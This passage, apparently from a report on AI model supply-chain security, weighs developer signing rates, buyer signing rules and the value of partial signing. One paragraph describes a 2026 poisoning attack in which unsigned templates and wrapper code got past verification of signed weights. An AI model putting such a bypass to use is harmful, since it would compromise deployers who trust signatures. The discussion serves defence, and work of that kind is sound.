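Few individual developers could keep a promise to sign everything they publish. Shittu and colleagues found that, among developers who made commits outside GitHub's website, only 5.9 per cent had ever signed one of those commits. Of these signers, 7 per cent had signed all of them, and 42 per cent had stopped signing while they continued to work. An unsigned commit from a known signer is therefore no warning. Companies such as NVIDIA, which sign automatically as part of publishing, could much more easily promise to sign everything. Their promise would still need a start date, because their older models may have no signatures.

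### Rules for buyers

Governments and large companies could require signatures when they buy AI systems. The four-registry study found no response to the US executive order, which is discouraging, but many people who publish free packages do not sell to the government and had little reason to respond. Schorlemmer and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to registries where government policy has more influence or a few organisations dominate. Model publishing is closer to the second case, since most derived models descend from a small number of base models. A rule that applied to the makers of those base models would cover the starting point of most other models.

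The effect would depend on what buyers required. Suppose buyers with a signing rule account for a tenth of downloads, and 5 per cent of all other downloads are protected, as in the example. If the rule only requires models to be signed, the protected share of these buyers' downloads rises to 1 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 per cent, and the overall share rises from 5 to 5.5 per cent. If it also requires systems to verify the signature and block models without one, all of these buyers' downloads are protected and the overall share is 14.5 per cent. The stricter rule would also benefit a buyer even if no one else adopted it.

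### Is partial signing worth having?

The case for partial signing is that it helps careful deployers immediately and places little burden on others. A bank that runs only NVIDIA's signed models and checks them properly gets the full benefit even if everyone else ignores signatures. Signatures also help after a break-in at a hub, even if nobody had checked them before. They also catch accidental damage and careless attackers, which accounts for the difference between 5 and 20 per cent in the example.

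The case against partly adopted signing is that signatures can make people trust things nobody has checked. In the attack described in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), the defender verified a signature on some files, such as the weights, but not on the templates and wrapper code that prepare the model's input, so the verification did not stop the attack. The paper concludes that partial signing is not enough to protect a model's behaviour when it runs, and that signing the whole bundle and checking it each time the model runs would prevent the attack. OMS avoids part of this problem by covering the model's whole folder, but files can still go unchecked if a user keeps wrapper code elsewhere or tells the software to ignore extra files.

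A badge on a website carries a greater risk of false assurance, because users see a favourable result without verifying anything themselves. But a deployer who checks nothing was exposed before the badge appeared. The badge makes things worse only if it leads people to drop other precautions, such as storing the hash of a version they have tested. Nobody seems to have studied whether it does.

Hubs could reduce the risk by showing a missing signature as a failure when the developer has declared that it signs everything. Hugging Face shows no status for unsigned commits, so an attacker can avoid any warning by leaving out the signature.
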